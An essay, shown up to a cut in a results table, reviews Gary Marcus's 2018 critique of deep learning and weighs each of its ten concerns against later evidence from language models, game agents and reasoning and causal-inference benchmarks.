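# Gary Marcus's "Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal" (2018) and how its ten concerns have held up

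## What the 2018 paper claimed and how researchers first answered

On 2 January 2018, almost five years before ChatGPT, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus posted *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal*, a paper about the limits of deep learning, the technique behind most current artificial intelligence. It lists ten concerns about the systems of the time. Marcus argues that researchers must supplement deep learning with other techniques to reach artificial general intelligence, which he describes as a human-like flexibility in solving unfamiliar problems. Prominent deep learning researchers attacked the paper within days.

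Marcus worked in the psychology and neural science departments of New York University and had argued since the 1990s that neural networks alone cannot account for the human mind. He had also founded a machine-learning company, Geometric Intelligence, and sold it to Uber before launching Uber's AI laboratory, as Joyner (2017) reported in *NYU's Gary Marcus is an Artificial Intelligence Contrarian*.

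### Neural networks before and after 2018

A neural network is a program made of many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit holds a number. In the first layer, the numbers might be the brightness of the pixels in a photograph. Each unit in a later layer multiplies each number from the layer before by a connection strength, called a weight, and adds up the results. The last layer gives the answer, such as "cat" or "lorry". Deep learning means training networks with many layers by adjusting the weights to reduce error on data.

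In 2017 the data was usually labelled, meaning that people had marked each photograph with its category. Training compares the network's answer with the label. An algorithm called back-propagation works out how much each weight contributed to the error, and gradient descent then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. The network that set off the deep learning boom in 2012 had 60 million weights and learned about a thousand categories from roughly a million labelled photographs.

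The main stage of training a large language model (LLM) uses no labels. The model learns to predict each next piece of a very large body of text. Researchers call this self-supervised pretraining because the text itself supplies the right answers. Developers then train the resulting "base model" further. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two common methods: supervised fine-tuning on specific datasets, and reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones. Through in-context learning, a finished LLM can also pick up a new task from instructions or examples in the prompt, with no change to its weights. Marcus's account of how networks learn includes nothing like this.

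A reasoning model is an LLM that developers have trained further, mainly by reinforcement learning, to write out intermediate steps before it answers. By late 2025, according to *RLP* (2025), the dominant recipe was next-word prediction, then supervised fine-tuning, and finally reinforcement learning. Developers often also put a harness around such a model, which is ordinary software that gives it tools, runs its commands and feeds back the results. The model itself is still a neural network trained by back-propagation.

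### The ten concerns

Nine of the paper's ten titles open with the words "Deep learning thus far". In the paper's order, they go on:

1. "is data hungry". A person can learn an invented word from its definition alone, while networks worked best with thousands, millions or even billions of examples.
2. "is shallow and has limited capacity for transfer". A network that played the video game Breakout well failed when researchers changed the height of the paddle.
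3. "has no natural way to deal with hierarchical structure". Sentences hold clauses inside clauses, but most language networks treated a sentence as a flat string of words.
4. "has struggled with open-ended inference". Reading systems could find an answer that a passage states outright, and did far worse when they had to combine sentences or add background knowledge.
5. "is not sufficiently transparent". Nobody can read off what each of several million weights stands for.
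6. "has not been well integrated with prior knowledge". Researchers who trained a network to predict how towers of blocks fall gave it no laws of physics, and it had to approximate them from pixels.
7. "cannot inherently distinguish causation from correlation". Taller children know more words because both height and vocabulary grow with age, and a network learns the correlation more easily than the reason for it.
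8. "presumes a largely stable world, in ways that may be problematic". This title lacks the "thus far". The rules of the board game Go never change, but politics and economies do.
9. "works well as an approximation, but its answers often cannot be fully trusted". Image systems had mistaken lightly defaced stop signs for speed limit signs.
10. "is difficult to engineer with". Engineers could make a system work in a limited set of circumstances but could not guarantee that it would work in others.

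Read strictly, a title with "thus far" in it covers only the record up to 2017, so no later system can prove it wrong. But some of the wording also makes claims about the nature of deep learning, such as that it has "no natural way" to handle hierarchy or cannot "inherently" tell cause from correlation. Marcus goes further still on language, writing that deep learning becomes "a square peg slammed into a round hole" when the task is to map a potentially infinite range of sentences onto an equally vast range of meanings, as understanding language requires.

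The paper also has a narrower subject than its title suggests. Marcus treats deep learning, "as it is primarily used", as a statistical technique for classifying patterns. A footnote excludes other uses, including generative models and the learning of probability distributions. LLMs fit both descriptions, since they generate text by computing a probability for every possible next piece. The footnote doesn't exempt them from the critique, however, because choosing the next word from a fixed vocabulary is formally a classification task, and Marcus himself remarks that a classifier's outputs can represent words or "virtually anything else". But it does help explain why the paper hardly mentions text generators, which later accounted for most of the progress.

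### Why a network turned 15 into 14

The list is based on one experiment, which Marcus first ran in 1997. He trained small three-layer networks on the identity function, f(x) = x, which returns whatever number it is given. Each input and output unit stood for one binary digit, so the number 7 switched on the units for 4, 2 and 1. The training set contained only even numbers, such as 2, 4, 8 and 12. The networks learned to copy those numbers and some even numbers that weren't in the training set, such as 6 and 14, but they failed on all the odd numbers. For 15, the output was 14.

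Marcus (2020), in *The Next Decade in AI*, gives a version with four-digit numbers. After training on examples such as 0010, 1000, 1010 and 0100, a network typically behaves like this:

| Input | Last digit familiar from training? | Typical output |
|---|---|---|
| 1100 | yes | 1100 |
| 0110 | yes | 0110 |
| 0011 | no | 0010 |
| 1001 | no | 1000 |
| 1111 | no | 1110 |

The cause lies in the arithmetic of training. Gradient descent changes each weight by this amount:

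change in weight = −(step size) × (error signal at the receiving unit) × (activity of the sending unit)

Every even number ends in 0 in binary, so the last input unit had an activity of 0 in every training example. Training changes a weight in proportion to the activity of the unit it leads out of, so the weights leading out of that unit stayed at their random starting values. The correct value for the last output unit was also always 0, and the network learned to produce 0 there for any input. When given 15, or 1111, it copied the first three digits correctly but produced 0 for the fourth, giving 1110, or 14. Marcus found that adding hidden units or layers did not help, nor did training the network beforehand on odd numbers in a different context.

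A one-line computer program doesn't have this problem, because it applies a rule that holds for any value of a variable, x. Marcus calls this symbol manipulation. He uses "training space" to mean the region of possible inputs that the training examples cover. Interpolation is generalizing to new cases inside that region, and extrapolation is generalizing to cases outside it. His central claim is that networks of this type interpolate but do not extrapolate.

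The experiment is easy to reproduce. Mitchell and Bowers (2021), in *Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap*, trained a simple fully connected network on the 16 even numbers from 0 to 30 and tested it on the 16 odd ones. Over 100 runs, it averaged 100% on the even numbers and 12% on the odd. They then made one change. They used the same weights at every digit position, so that what the network learned about the other digits also applied to the last one. Accuracy on the odd numbers rose to 100%. This weight sharing is convolution, a standard part of image-recognition networks that predates Marcus's experiment.

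So the result does not hold for all neural networks. Marcus had acknowledged this in 2018, writing that convolution solves this one class of problem but that the solution "is not general". Part of his complaint still applies to the convolutional network, because a human designer knew that one binary digit works like another and built that knowledge in.

The network in the experiment may not have made a mistake, because "copy the number" and "copy the number but always end with 0" fit every training example equally well. Mitchell, Minervini and colleagues (2018) report in *Extrapolation in NLP* that many readers ridiculed the task, which they attribute partly to its lack of a unique right answer. People and the network bring different assumptions to the data. People favour plain copying because they see at once that all the positions hold the same kind of symbol. Mitchell and Bowers point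 out that the task would be much harder for people too if the digits were replaced with arbitrary symbols that differ from place to place and their order were shuffled in the output.

Mitchell, Minervini and colleagues nevertheless thought the problem "endemic throughout machine learning", because real training data nearly always leave some directions of variation unexplored. One test in *Neural Arithmetic Logic Units* (2018) supports them. Standard networks learned to reproduce ordinary numbers between −5 and 5, but their errors rose steeply outside that range. How inputs are encoded also matters. According to *Generalizing Outside the Training Set* (2020), a network that gives each symbol a separate unit cannot extend an identity rule to new symbols, but one that represents each symbol with many shared units can do so partly. LLMs also represent words with shared units, so the 1997 result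 does not directly apply to them.

### From one failure to several concerns

Marcus writes that many of the problems on his list "can be seen as" extensions of the failure to extrapolate. He names data hunger, poor transfer, easy fooling and weak open-ended inference. On this view, networks are data-hungry because they cope only with cases close to their examples and need more examples to cope with more cases. Transfer fails in Breakout when the paddle is moved to a new height, because the training games included no such screens. Inference from a text fails because no set of examples can cover everything a reader might conclude.

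The concern that networks are easily fooled fits the scheme less well. A turtle that researchers 3D-printed to make a network classify it as a rifle is plausibly far from any training photograph, but a stop sign with a few marks on it is, by most measures, very close to one. Calling the sign "outside the training space" requires a notion of distance that the odd-numbers example does not supply. Marcus also does not derive every concern from extrapolation. He explains opacity and the confusion of cause with correlation separately, and he treats the difficulty of engineering as a consequence of all the other problems together.

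### Four remedies and a forecast

Marcus wanted researchers to keep using deep learning as "one tool among many," and he proposed four places to look for others.

Marcus proposed more work on unsupervised learning, which does without human labels, and on hybrid systems that would use deep learning for perception and symbol manipulation for inference and abstraction. He also recommended drawing on cognitive and developmental psychology, including what infants seem to know from birth about objects, space and time. Finally, he called for harder tests, such as answering open questions about an arbitrary video, reasoning about school science, applying what a system had learned from one game to another, or assembling furniture from instructions.

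The section on unsupervised learning contains the paper's most testable forecast. Yann LeCun, a deep learning pioneer who then directed AI research at Facebook, had proposed training networks to predict the next frame of a video, so that the video itself supplied the correct answers. Marcus thought the approach useful but wrote that it would not "inherently solve" the problems he had listed. He wrote that it would still leave "data hungry systems that lack explicit variables" and that he saw "no advance there towards open-ended inference, interpretability or debuggability".

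LeCun's proposal, applied to words instead of video frames, describes the pretraining of an LLM. Marcus was writing about video, and the word "inherently" leaves him some room to defend his claim, but the principle is the same. The sentence about open-ended inference is definite enough to be right or wrong.

### The replies of January 2018

Thomas Dietterich, whom Marcus counts among the founders of machine learning, answered first, in at least ten tweets. He called the paper disappointing and complained in his first tweet, which TNW reproduces, that Marcus barely addressed achievements such as machine translation and played down others. His main technical objection, reported in Synced's *Gary Marcus’ Deep Learning Critique Triggers Backlash* (2018), was that deep learning "learns representations as well as mappings". He explained that a translation network reads a sentence, represents it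 in memory and generates a new sentence from that representation, and that it does this better than anything symbolic AI had produced.

Dietterich also rejected the distinction between interpolation and extrapolation. He argued in a tweet that no method extrapolates. In his view, a system that seems to extrapolate has found a representation in which unfamiliar cases resemble familiar ones, so it is still interpolating. Mitchell, Minervini and colleagues, who cite the tweet, objected that Halley used Newton's law of gravity to predict the return of a comet whose orbital period was twice as long as any Newton had known. Dietterich could reply that Newton's law is such a representation, because it treats comets and planets alike. The question would then be whether training on data finds the right representation. It did not in the copying experiment, where the networks had hidden layers that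 could have formed one, but nothing in the data led them to treat the last digit like the others. The experiment does not rule out a different result with richer data.

LeCun said Dietterich was "exactly right". He suggested that Marcus had confused deep learning with supervised learning, which uses labels, and said the number of valuable recommendations Marcus had made was "exactly zero". The charge of confusion is unfair, since Marcus writes that deep learning and unsupervised learning "are not in logical opposition" and devotes a section to LeCun's own proposal. It is more justified for his list of concerns, where nearly every example is a system that learned from labelled data or from a game's score.

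Marcus and LeCun disagreed less about the state of the field than their tone suggests. In a talk at New York University, summarised in NYU Tandon's *The Revolution Will Not be Supervised” Promises Facebook’s Yann LeCun*, LeCun said that none of the AI systems of the day was "real AI" and that unsupervised learning would be essential to progress. According to a Wired article later in 2018, quoted by pbokelly (2018) in *How to Teach Artificial Intelligence Some Common Sense*, he accepted that deep learning needed too much data, could not reason and lacked common sense. He thought that deep learning, properly designed, would overcome these problems, while Marcus thought it would need help from other methods.

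Marcus set out his side that December in *Why Robot Brains Need Symbols* (Nautilus, 2018), after a second round of argument on Twitter. He denied hating deep learning, which his own company had used. He objected to the idea that it "might, all by itself, get us to general intelligence", given a little more time and data. He conceded to Dietterich that nobody had formally proved any limit on deep learning. The evidence for limits was empirical, he wrote, and he cited weak reasoning, poor language comprehension and how easy networks are to fool. Because this evidence was not a formal proof, better systems could overturn it.

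### Three ways to read the paper

Much of the later argument over whether Marcus was right comes from people judging different claims. If the paper is read as a description of the systems of 2017, its accuracy depends on what those systems could do. Marcus drew most of his examples from published experiments, and his critics mainly faulted him for what he left out. Because this reading covers only the systems of 2017, nothing that happened after 2018 can count against it, and it gives no guidance about later systems.

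The paper can also be read as making a stronger claim about what deep learning can do in principle. Marcus grants that, with infinite data, a deep network could represent any finite deterministic mapping from inputs to outputs, and he finds no flaw in the underlying mathematics. The stronger claim must therefore be that back-propagation on limited data will not yield abstractions that hold outside the training space. Later evidence bears fully on this claim. If an ordinary neural network, without any symbolic machinery from its designers, comes to do reliably what one of the ten concerns rules out, that concern was wrong as a statement of principle, even if it fairly described deep learning in 2017.

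Marcus also concludes in the abstract that deep learning alone will not reach general intelligence. This could be true even if engineers answered all ten concerns, provided the answers came from outside deep learning, so judging it depends on what counts as outside. A network that calls a calculator or runs a computer program is clearly a hybrid in one sense, but Marcus uses the term more broadly. In his 2001 book *The Algebraic Mind*, he distinguished neural networks that have some internal equivalent of variables and operations on them from networks that have none, and criticized only the latter. By that standard, a network that learned to handle variables purely from data might count as a success for both deep learning and symbol manipulation.

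## Learning from little data, transfer and common-sense reasoning

Marcus's first four concerns and his sixth are about how well a network handles things missing from its training examples. The evidence on all five has changed since 2018, much more for some than for others.

### Data hunger

Marcus used an invented word, *schmister*, to show how little data people need to learn a concept. Told that a schmister is a sister over the age of 10 but under the age of 21, and perhaps given one example, a listener can work out whether a friend has a schmister and whether their own parents still do. Marcus attributed this to a capacity to represent relationships between "algebra-like variables". He wrote that deep learning had no mechanism for learning an abstraction from an explicit verbal definition.

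Two years later a language model did something close to this. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) gave the model definitions of made-up words and asked it to use each one in a sentence. The prompt included an example of the task with a different made-up word. Given the definition of a "Gigamuru" as a type of Japanese musical instrument, GPT-3 wrote about having one that was a gift from an uncle and loving to play it at home. This ability to learn from the prompt, called in-context learning, is the main answer to Marcus's first concern.

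This was a weak test, because Brown and colleagues printed only a handful of sentences and judged them by eye, and because writing a plausible sentence about an instrument is easier than applying an age range to somebody's family. A harder test of learning from few examples is ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles from 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper from the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, LLMs without extra reasoning still did poorly on these puzzles in March 2026. The best reasoning models now score 98.5%, according to ARC Prize. In-context learning was therefore enough for unfamiliar abstract rules only when combined with written-out reasoning.

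Building the model, however, takes far more text than a child encounters. GPT-3 trained on about 300 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and Meta's Llama 3, in 2024, trained on more than 15 trillion. BabyLM, a competition to train language models on limited text, allows at most 100 million words, roughly what a child has heard by the age of 13. At three-quarters of a word per token, GPT-3 trained on over 2,000 times as many words as that child has heard, and Llama 3 on over 100,000 times as many. The comparison somewhat overstates the child's efficiency, because a child also learns by seeing and handling things, and doesn't learn dozens of languages and several programming languages. But adjusting for these differences would not close a gap of five orders of magnitude. The need for large amounts of data is almost gone as an obstacle to teaching a finished model a new task,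 but it has grown much greater for building the model.

### Transfer from one game to another

Marcus took his main evidence on transfer from Breakout, in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks. Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017), in *Schema Networks*, trained a deep reinforcement learning agent called A3C on the standard game and then had it play altered versions with no further training. They compared it with their own system, the Schema Network, which receives a list of objects instead of raw pixels, learns rules about what causes what, and plans backwards from a reward. In one condition they gave A3C data about the objects too. These were the average scores:

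| Change to the game | A3C, pixels only | A3C with object data | Schema Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paddle a few pixels higher | 0.60 | 11.10 | 41.42 |
| Wall in the middle of the screen | 9.55 | 8.00 | 35.22 |
| Bricks that reappear in random places | 6.83 | 6.88 | 21.38 |
| Three balls to juggle, no bricks | −39.35 | −17.52 | −0.11 |

The experiment was weaker evidence than Marcus made it sound. Kansky and colleagues had trained A3C on only 200,000 frames and gave no score for it on the standard game, so nobody can tell from the table how much the changes hurt its performance. It may not have played the standard game well either.

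Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) ran a much better version of this test in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*. Their agents had trained on 200 million frames of each Atari game, about 39 days of continuous play, and they compared each agent's score before and after they changed the game. Most of the changes made the games easier. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, they stopped the cars. In Pong, they froze the opponent's paddle after it returned the ball.

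More than 120 people practised a game for 10 to 15 minutes and then played both versions. Their average scores rose on 13 of the 15 games. IMPALA, the most robust deep learning agent, lost more than half its score on 10 of the 15, and the other agents did worse. In Pong, agents failed when the opponent stopped moving because they had learned to rely on the opponent's paddle, which normally follows the ball up and down and so indicates its height. Marcus's description was still accurate in 2025 for agents that learn a single game from its score.

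LLMs bring a great deal of other knowledge to a new game, and a later benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, tests what they can do with it. It consists of small games on a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells. The player gets a few controls and no instructions, and has to discover the rules and the aim. The designers left out words, numbers and familiar symbols, and tried to make the games unlike existing video games. Ten members of the public tried each game. The foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten finished each one.

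The score depends on how many actions a model takes compared with a good but not exceptional human tester:

level score = [the smaller of 1.15 and (human actions ÷ model actions)]²

A model that needs twice as many actions as the human gets 25% for the level. Later levels count for more, and in a five-level game the first is worth only one-fifteenth of the total. The test cuts a model off at about five times the human number of actions, so a model that cleared only the first level of every game, just before the cut-off, would score about 0.27%. In March 2026 the four frontier models that the foundation tested scored between 0.10% and 0.50%, which means they made almost no progress through the games.

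Scores soon rose. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on an adapted one, where it used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In November, its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on the adapted one. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026).

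The standard setup lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep, while the adapted one preserves its internal reasoning between moves and compresses long histories. This difference matters a lot. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* attributes an earlier OpenAI model's 7.8% score to the official setup, which discarded the model's reasoning after every action. Neither setup, as ARC Prize describes them, tells the model how to play. It seems fair to count the adapted scores as the model's own, since human players also remember their thinking from the last move.

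It is harder to say whether this is transfer in Marcus's sense. A developer could train a model on thousands of games made to resemble the benchmark, and the foundation tried to guard against that by keeping the test games private and making them unlike the public ones. It had seen how narrow a prepared solution can be when Claude Opus 4.6, using a harness that researchers had built around a few public games, went from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0.0% on another. Skill at the older puzzles also doesn't automatically carry over to the games. In October, according to ARC Prize, Meta's Muse Spark Open scored 89% on ARC-AGI-1 and 57.5% on its harder successor, but 0.42% on the games.

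Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called the model impressive and said the key question was how robust its ability is. Nobody has yet published a test of these models on altered versions of games they already play well, as Blüml and colleagues did for Atari agents. Still, a system that works out an unfamiliar game in fewer moves than most people is not "shallow" in the way the Breakout agent was. The second concern now holds for narrow game-playing agents and weaker LLMs, but no longer for the best LLMs on this kind of task.

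### Hierarchical structure

In 2017, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni invented a small language called SCAN to test whether networks learn how the parts of a sentence fit together. A network reads a command and must write out the actions. For example, "walk and jump twice" means WALK JUMP JUMP, because "twice" applies only to "jump". Recurrent networks trained on a random selection of commands got nearly all of the remaining commands right. In another test, the training commands included "walk twice", "look twice" and so on, but "jump" appeared only on its own. The networks then got about one in a hundred right when tested on "jump twice" and other new combinations. Marcus quoted Lake and Baroni's conclusion that such networks "fail spectacularly" when a task requires systematic combination.

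Researchers later overcame this problem in two different ways. Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, changed only the prompt given to an already trained LLM. The model first broke a long command into shorter ones, then translated these in order, with its earlier answers included in the prompt. With 14 worked examples, it translated at least 99% of commands correctly, including commands longer than any in the examples, compared with 16% for ordinary step-by-step prompting. However, the researchers had shown the model how to break a command apart, which is much of what SCAN was meant to test.

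Lake and Baroni published their own answer, *Human-like Systematic Generalization through a Meta-learning Neural Network*, in *Nature* in 2023. They trained a standard transformer, the type of network used in LLMs, with no added symbolic machinery. The training used a long series of small invented languages, each with different word meanings, so the network could do well only by learning how to combine new words. It then matched people on a test with made-up instructions and made very few errors on the "jump" problem. But it still failed on SCAN commands that needed longer outputs than it had practised, so it had learned to combine words only in familiar ways.

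ARC-AGI-2, a more recent test of combination, uses grids instead of words. The solver must apply several rules in sequence, or work out from one part of a grid what to do to another. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports a top model score of 3.0% as of May 2025, below the 5% that the test's designers treated as meaningful. ARC Prize lists GPT-6.2 at 95.8%.

Some of that rise may come from practice on similar puzzles. During one ARC-AGI-2 check, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred in its reasoning to the benchmark's colour code (3 for green, 6 for magenta), although the prompt had not mentioned it. The foundation concludes in *ARC-AGI-3* that ARC puzzles are well represented in the model's training data. It also believes that developers may have covered the range of possible puzzles so densely, "either incidentally or intentionally", that a model has less need to adapt. Purpose-built systems also do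 well. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that four teams passed 85% on the competition's private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles.

Marcus's claim that deep learning has "no natural way" to deal with hierarchy was still wrong as a statement of principle, because an ordinary transformer can learn to combine parts from data alone. Whether it can do so reliably at lengths and depths far beyond its training examples is a separate question, which came up again in 2025.

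### Open-ended inference and the dispute of 2025

Marcus's fourth concern was that no deep learning system could draw open-ended inferences from real-world knowledge with anything like human accuracy. He gave the example that a reader who cannot tell "John promised Mary to leave" from "John promised to leave Mary" will not know who is leaving whom. Reasoning models are the obvious counter-evidence, but in June 2025 a group at Apple argued that the models' reasoning was less general than it looked.

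In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) gave reasoning models four kinds of puzzle whose size they could increase step by step. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, never placing a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 5 discs need 31 moves and 10 need 1,023. The models did well on small puzzles, but beyond a certain size their accuracy fell to zero. Near that point they also began to write less reasoning, although they had room for more. Giving them the solution procedure in the prompt hardly helped, which is the most damaging result because following a known procedure takes no insight.

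Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which listed Anthropic's Claude Opus as a co-author. Lawsen made three points:

- The models had to print every move, and the largest puzzles needed more text than the limit allowed.
- Some of the river-crossing puzzles, with six or more pairs of travellers and a boat for three, have no solution, and the Apple group had counted them as failures.
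- When Lawsen asked for a short program that would print the moves for 15 discs, models wrote a correct one.

The second point is right. The first explains less than Lawsen suggested. At roughly ten tokens a move, the 1,023 moves for 10 discs take about 10,000 tokens, far below the limit of 64,000, yet the models were already failing at around 10 discs. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, a follow-up by Dellibarda Varela and colleagues (2025), partly supported both sides. Once the researchers removed the impossible cases, models solved river crossings with more than 100 pairs. On the Tower of Hanoi, they still had trouble at about 8 discs, even when they could work through the puzzle in stages. Writing a program shows that a model knows the procedure, but the Apple group had mainly questioned whether models could carry it out.

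Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, tested extrapolation more directly. They trained small language models from scratch on strings of letters, with rules such as shifting every letter along the alphabet. Because they made all the data themselves, they knew exactly what it left out. The models wrote convincing steps for rules they had practised, but failed on new combinations of rules and on strings of a different length. A little extra training on the new cases fixed these failures. The experiment is well controlled, and it repeats at a larger scale what Marcus had found with odd and even numbers. But these models were tiny and had seen only letter puzzles, so the result is weak evidence about a network trained on trillions of words.

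Newer results contradict any general claim that reasoning models cannot go beyond familiar problems. One of the models in the Apple study, o3-mini, scored 3.0% on ARC-AGI-2 in May 2025. Eighteen months later, the leading models were solving nearly all of those puzzles and working out games that nobody had explained to them, and AI systems had proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades. However, the ARC games do not test the study's finding about long, exact procedures. *ARC-AGI-3* mentions a late level of one game that takes about 50 moves, a twentieth of the number needed to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 10 discs.

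The successes are also mostly on problems where a program or a rule can check the answer. Marcus expects the new models to do best in such areas and to have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks. The fourth concern was badly wrong about inference in general, and it still holds only for problems where nobody can easily check the conclusion.

### Prior knowledge and common sense

Marcus's sixth concern is that deep learning makes poor use of what people already know. His examples included whether a polyester shirt would do as the main ingredient of a salad, whether pushing a pin into a carrot leaves a hole in the carrot or in the pin, and how a cyclist should deal with a rope caught in the spokes. He wrote that deep learning had "little to offer" such problems, and that as far as he knew nobody had tried using it on the first two.

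Any current chatbot answers all three sensibly. On its own this is weak evidence, since the shirt and carrot questions have been in print since 2015 and their answers are probably in the training data. School science, which Marcus had proposed as one of his harder tests, is a better guide. In 2016 the best system in a public contest scored 59.3% on eighth-grade science questions. In *From 'F' to 'A' on the N.Y. Regents Science Exams*, Clark, Etzioni and colleagues (2019) reported that their system, Aristo, scored more than 90% on the multiple-choice questions without diagrams from a New York eighth-grade exam. Aristo combined several methods, but most of the improvement came from language models that had learned by predicting missing words. Marcus's forecast that unsupervised learning would bring no advance towards open-ended inference therefore already looked doubtful in the year after he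 made it.

Marcus also wanted researchers to build in what they already knew, such as physics or the idea of an object. The game experiments partly support this. Blüml and colleagues also tested agents that receive a list of objects with their positions and colours. Changes of colour hardly affected these agents, and the best agent, which chose its moves with decision trees, lost about 20% of its score overall. But most changes to the gameplay still caused large losses, so the list of objects was not enough for the agents to learn which ones mattered.

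LLMs acquire knowledge from their pretraining text, and a user can add more in the prompt. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that this leaves them dependent on that knowledge. It says reasoning models do well only where their training covered the subject and answers can be checked exactly, whereas human reasoning isn't tied to knowledge of a field in this way. At the time, the best score on the benchmark's games was 0.50%. Higher scores since then weaken the argument, because the games require hardly any knowledge beyond objects, simple geometry and simple physics. Marcus was wrong that deep learning is not suited to commonsense questions, but he was right about the engineering problem, since nobody can yet write a law of physics into an LLM's weights and be sure that the model will follow it.

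## Causation, opacity, a changing world and reliability

The other five concerns are about whether people can rely on what a network has learned. These have held up better since 2018 than Marcus's concerns about learning and reasoning.

### Causation and correlation

In Marcus's example, a network trained on children's heights and vocabularies can predict either from the other. The fact that age drives both doesn't matter for prediction, but it does matter when somebody wants to change one of them. Researchers write P(vocabulary | height) for the vocabulary expected in a child who happens to have a certain height, and P(vocabulary | do(height)) for the vocabulary expected if somebody had set the child's height. Expected vocabulary rises with height in the first case but stays the same in the second, because making a child taller doesn't teach the child any words.

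The table alone cannot show this, however long it is, because the same numbers fit either direction of cause:

P(height) × P(vocabulary | height) = P(vocabulary) × P(height | vocabulary)

An unrecorded common cause, such as age, could also explain the same data. This limit applies to every method that learns only from observation. In *Causal Parrots* (2023), Zečević, Willig and colleagues cite a theorem that observational data cannot settle causal questions without causal assumptions. Marcus was therefore right that deep learning cannot "inherently" tell causation from correlation, but a symbolic program given only the same data could not do so either. Any learner needs assumptions from outside the data or the chance to experiment.

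LLMs can get the assumptions from text. Kıcıman and colleagues reported in *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models* (2023) that LLMs scored highly at naming the cause in a pair of variables, such as altitude and temperature. Zečević and colleagues replied that the models were reciting. Wikipedia already states that temperature falls with altitude, so a model can repeat the fact without working it out from measurements, and it will repeat false statements just as readily. This objection is weaker than it sounds, since most people also learned about altitude from somebody else. By Zečević and colleagues' own definition, a model counts as causal for a given question if it supplies the right causal fact, regardless of where it got that fact. In practice, the important question is how well models do when nobody has written the answer down.

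Older models did much worse in that situation. *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks* (Srivastava, Nagalapatti and colleagues, 2025) tested models on causal graphs, diagrams with an arrow from each cause to its effect. A model given only the name and variables of three small textbook graphs reproduced every arrow, which strongly suggests memorization. An LLM-based method scored 0.93 out of 1 on one of these graphs, but 0.54 on a graph about Alzheimer's disease that experts had published after the model's training. The Alzheimer's graph may also be harder in itself, because the five experts who drew it disagreed about many of the arrows.

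*Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced Corr2Cause, a test of causal reasoning that removes real-world knowledge by naming its variables with letters such as A, B and C. Each question lists which variables correlate and gives a causal claim, and the model must decide whether the claim follows. A claim counts as valid only if it holds in every causal graph that fits the listed facts. Suppose that A and B each correlate with C but not with each other, and that no other variables exist. Then A and B must both be causes of C, because if C caused them both, or lay between them in a chain, A and B would correlate too. All 17 models tested scored close to random guessing. Extra training on Corr2Cause questions raised scores a great deal, but scores fell again when the researchers reworded the questions or renamed the variables.

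Reasoning models have since scored much higher on Corr2Cause. On F1, a score that penalises both false alarms and missed cases, random guessing gets 20 and GPT-4 got 29. *Causal Reasoning in Pieces* (Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar, 2025) reports that OpenAI's o3-mini got 66 with a single prompt and 84 with the task split across four. Both versions described a standard algorithm for the task, so the model had to follow a method rather than find one.

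High scores on another popular test, CLADDER, are poor evidence of causal reasoning. The test gives a short story with probabilities and asks a yes-or-no question about cause and effect, and reasoning models now answer over 90% correctly. But Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, found that a simple statistical classifier scored 87% using only surface features, such as the length of the question and which of two probabilities was larger. When they deleted the background conditions and the description of what causes what, five leading LLMs lost at most 4.2 percentage points. This doesn't show that the models can't reason causally, since a capable person might take the same shortcut. On a similar test, CounterBench, every commercial LLM scored about 50%, which is chance, while four open models that the researchers had first trained on CLADDER questions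 scored between 59% and 72%. The researchers had asked the commercial models for one-word answers, and GPT-3.5 did about as well as GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning switched on. Because such different models scored about the same, the questions or the answer format may be partly responsible for the result.

The most informative recent test lets the model experiment. Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *ACED*, simulated production systems, such as greenhouses and data centres, whose output had dropped for a hidden reason. An agent, meaning a model that can take actions through a harness, had 15 experiments in which to find the cause among about 25 controls and recommend a repair. The designers assigned the causal role of each control at random, so reciting textbook knowledge didn't help. A repair passed if it achieved at least 90% of the best possible improvement:

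| What makes the fault hard to find | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only one setting reaches the hidden cause | 83% | 61% | 65% |
| The recorded data point in the wrong direction | 56% | 39% | 38% |
| Two settings work mainly in combination | 61% | 50% | 3% |
| Two independent causes | 6% | 0% | 2% |
| The treatment helps one group and harms another | 6% | 0% | 0% |

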